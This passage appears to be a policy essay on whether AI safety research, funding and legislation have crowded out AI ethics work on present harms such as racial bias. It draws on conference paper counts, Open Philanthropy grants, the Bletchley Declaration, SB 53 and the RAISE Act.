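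| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| AI safety papers | 34 | 1,282 |
| AI ethics papers | 318 | 1,213 |
| AI ethics papers focused on race | 17 | 69 |

AI safety overtook AI ethics in number of papers in 2025. But ethics papers nearly quadrupled while the conferences roughly tripled in size, so ethics' share of all conference papers rose slightly. Papers on race grew about as fast as ethics papers generally. Over all six years, the study counts almost twice as many ethics papers as safety papers.

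Figures from the main technical conferences give the critics more support. By 2025 ethics had fallen to 4.2 per cent of papers there, while safety had reached 6.4 per cent. Ethics might have grown faster without the competition. Safety's biggest increase came between 2023 and 2024, after ChatGPT, so the movement's money cannot be the only cause.

Silva is most persuasive on what safety researchers leave out. In the study, 11 per cent of safety abstracts mention any harm to people or social groups, against 78 per cent of ethics abstracts. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none mentions Black communities by name. Part of this gap arises because the study usually classifies work on social bias in language models as ethics. Silva acknowledges this and adds checks that don't depend on the classification, such as which words authors use for racial harm. Of 254 papers focused on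 race, only three describe the harm in the language of safety.

As a result, some harms don't fit neatly into either safety or ethics. Several papers found that filters meant to remove toxic language work badly for speakers of African American English. Safety measures caused that harm, but the researchers published their findings as ethics research.

Little of the published safety research is about extinction. Four topics close to the movement's fears (controlling AI, scheming, tests for dangerous abilities, and biological risk) account for 28 safety papers, or 1.3 per cent. Nearly three-quarters of the safety papers are about how models work inside, how to attack them and how to train them to behave. Companies would want much of this research even if nobody feared extinction. The count leaves out workshops, preprints and forums, where much alignment research appears, so the field as a whole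 has produced more than 28 papers on the four topics.

Safety research may also have grown at technical conferences because they favour the kind of question that safety researchers tend to ask. *Mind the Gap!* describes a complaint from engineers that calls for justice are hard to turn into something they can build and test. An engineer can measure whether a new method stops more attacks on a chatbot, but whether a hiring system is just depends partly on the employer and the law. Ethics research has grown despite this difficulty.

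### Money

Writing for AlgorithmWatch, Loi and colleagues say that longtermism and effective altruism receive "outsized resources", and cite the estimate of $336 million in AI safety grants from Open Philanthropy. That sum is large, but they give no total for AI ethics to compare it with. They also infer from job advertisements at OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2025 that the companies were hiring more for speculative dangers than for effects on society. Advertisements on one day are weak evidence, since a team that is already full doesn't advertise.

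To prove displacement, critics would need to show that the money would otherwise have gone to AI ethics. That is unlikely for the movement's own donors, who had focused on global poverty before turning to AI. Open Philanthropy's AI grants, if they displaced anything, probably took money from malaria nets rather than from research on facial recognition.

Public money is different, because a research agency or ministry might well have spent it on present harms. Open Philanthropy's contribution to the National Science Foundation's AI safety programme may have influenced how some of it was spent. Britain is a clearer case, because its AI institute dropped bias from its remit in 2025 but kept loss of control. But ministers cited crime and national security, so the narrower remit is better evidence that present harms lost priority than that effective altruists caused this.

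### Law

The Bletchley Declaration of 2023 is a good text for testing whether warnings of extinction crowd out other concerns, because people tied to effective altruism helped put frontier AI on the summit's agenda, and British critics complained at the time about its narrow focus. The declaration covers both kinds of danger but treats them differently.

| Part of the declaration | Present harms | Frontier risks |
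|---|---|---|
| Where the danger lies | Housing, jobs, education, health, justice | Cybersecurity, biotechnology, loss of control |
| What needs attention | Human rights, fairness, bias, privacy | Misuse, and AI that doesn't follow human intent |
| How urgent it is | "Critically important" | "Especially urgent" |
| Who is responsible | Nobody in particular | Companies that develop frontier AI |
| What governments will do | Support work already under way elsewhere | Research, safety tests, new policies and more summits |

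The text addresses present harms first and in strong terms, but most of its specific commitments concern frontier AI. The organisers left bias to other international bodies, which is a reasonable division of labour if those bodies can act, though a country that relies on them still needs its own laws.

A legislature can address extinction risk and other concerns at once. The European Union's AI Act bans social scoring, regulates AI used in hiring, and sets safety duties for the most powerful models.

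In the United States the gap is wider. People tied to the movement devised the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely on. According to Silva, companies' frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most would not require a company to act if its model disadvantaged Black people in housing or employment. When the states made these voluntary frameworks a legal requirement, they largely kept the focus on the same dangers.

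This is the best evidence for the critics, because it connects the movement's idea of risk to the contents of a law. But the law's omission of present harms doesn't show that it crowded them out. American civil-rights law already forbids discrimination in hiring and housing, whatever software the employer or landlord uses, whereas developers had no comparable duty to plan for a catastrophe. And nobody has shown that California would have passed a stronger law on algorithmic bias without SB 53.

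Companies could add present harms to their frameworks without dropping anything. Nvidia's framework already covers "unlawful discrimination at scale", which triggers a mandatory review by an independent ethics committee, and the framework from Cohere, an AI company, already covers discriminatory results from ordinary use.
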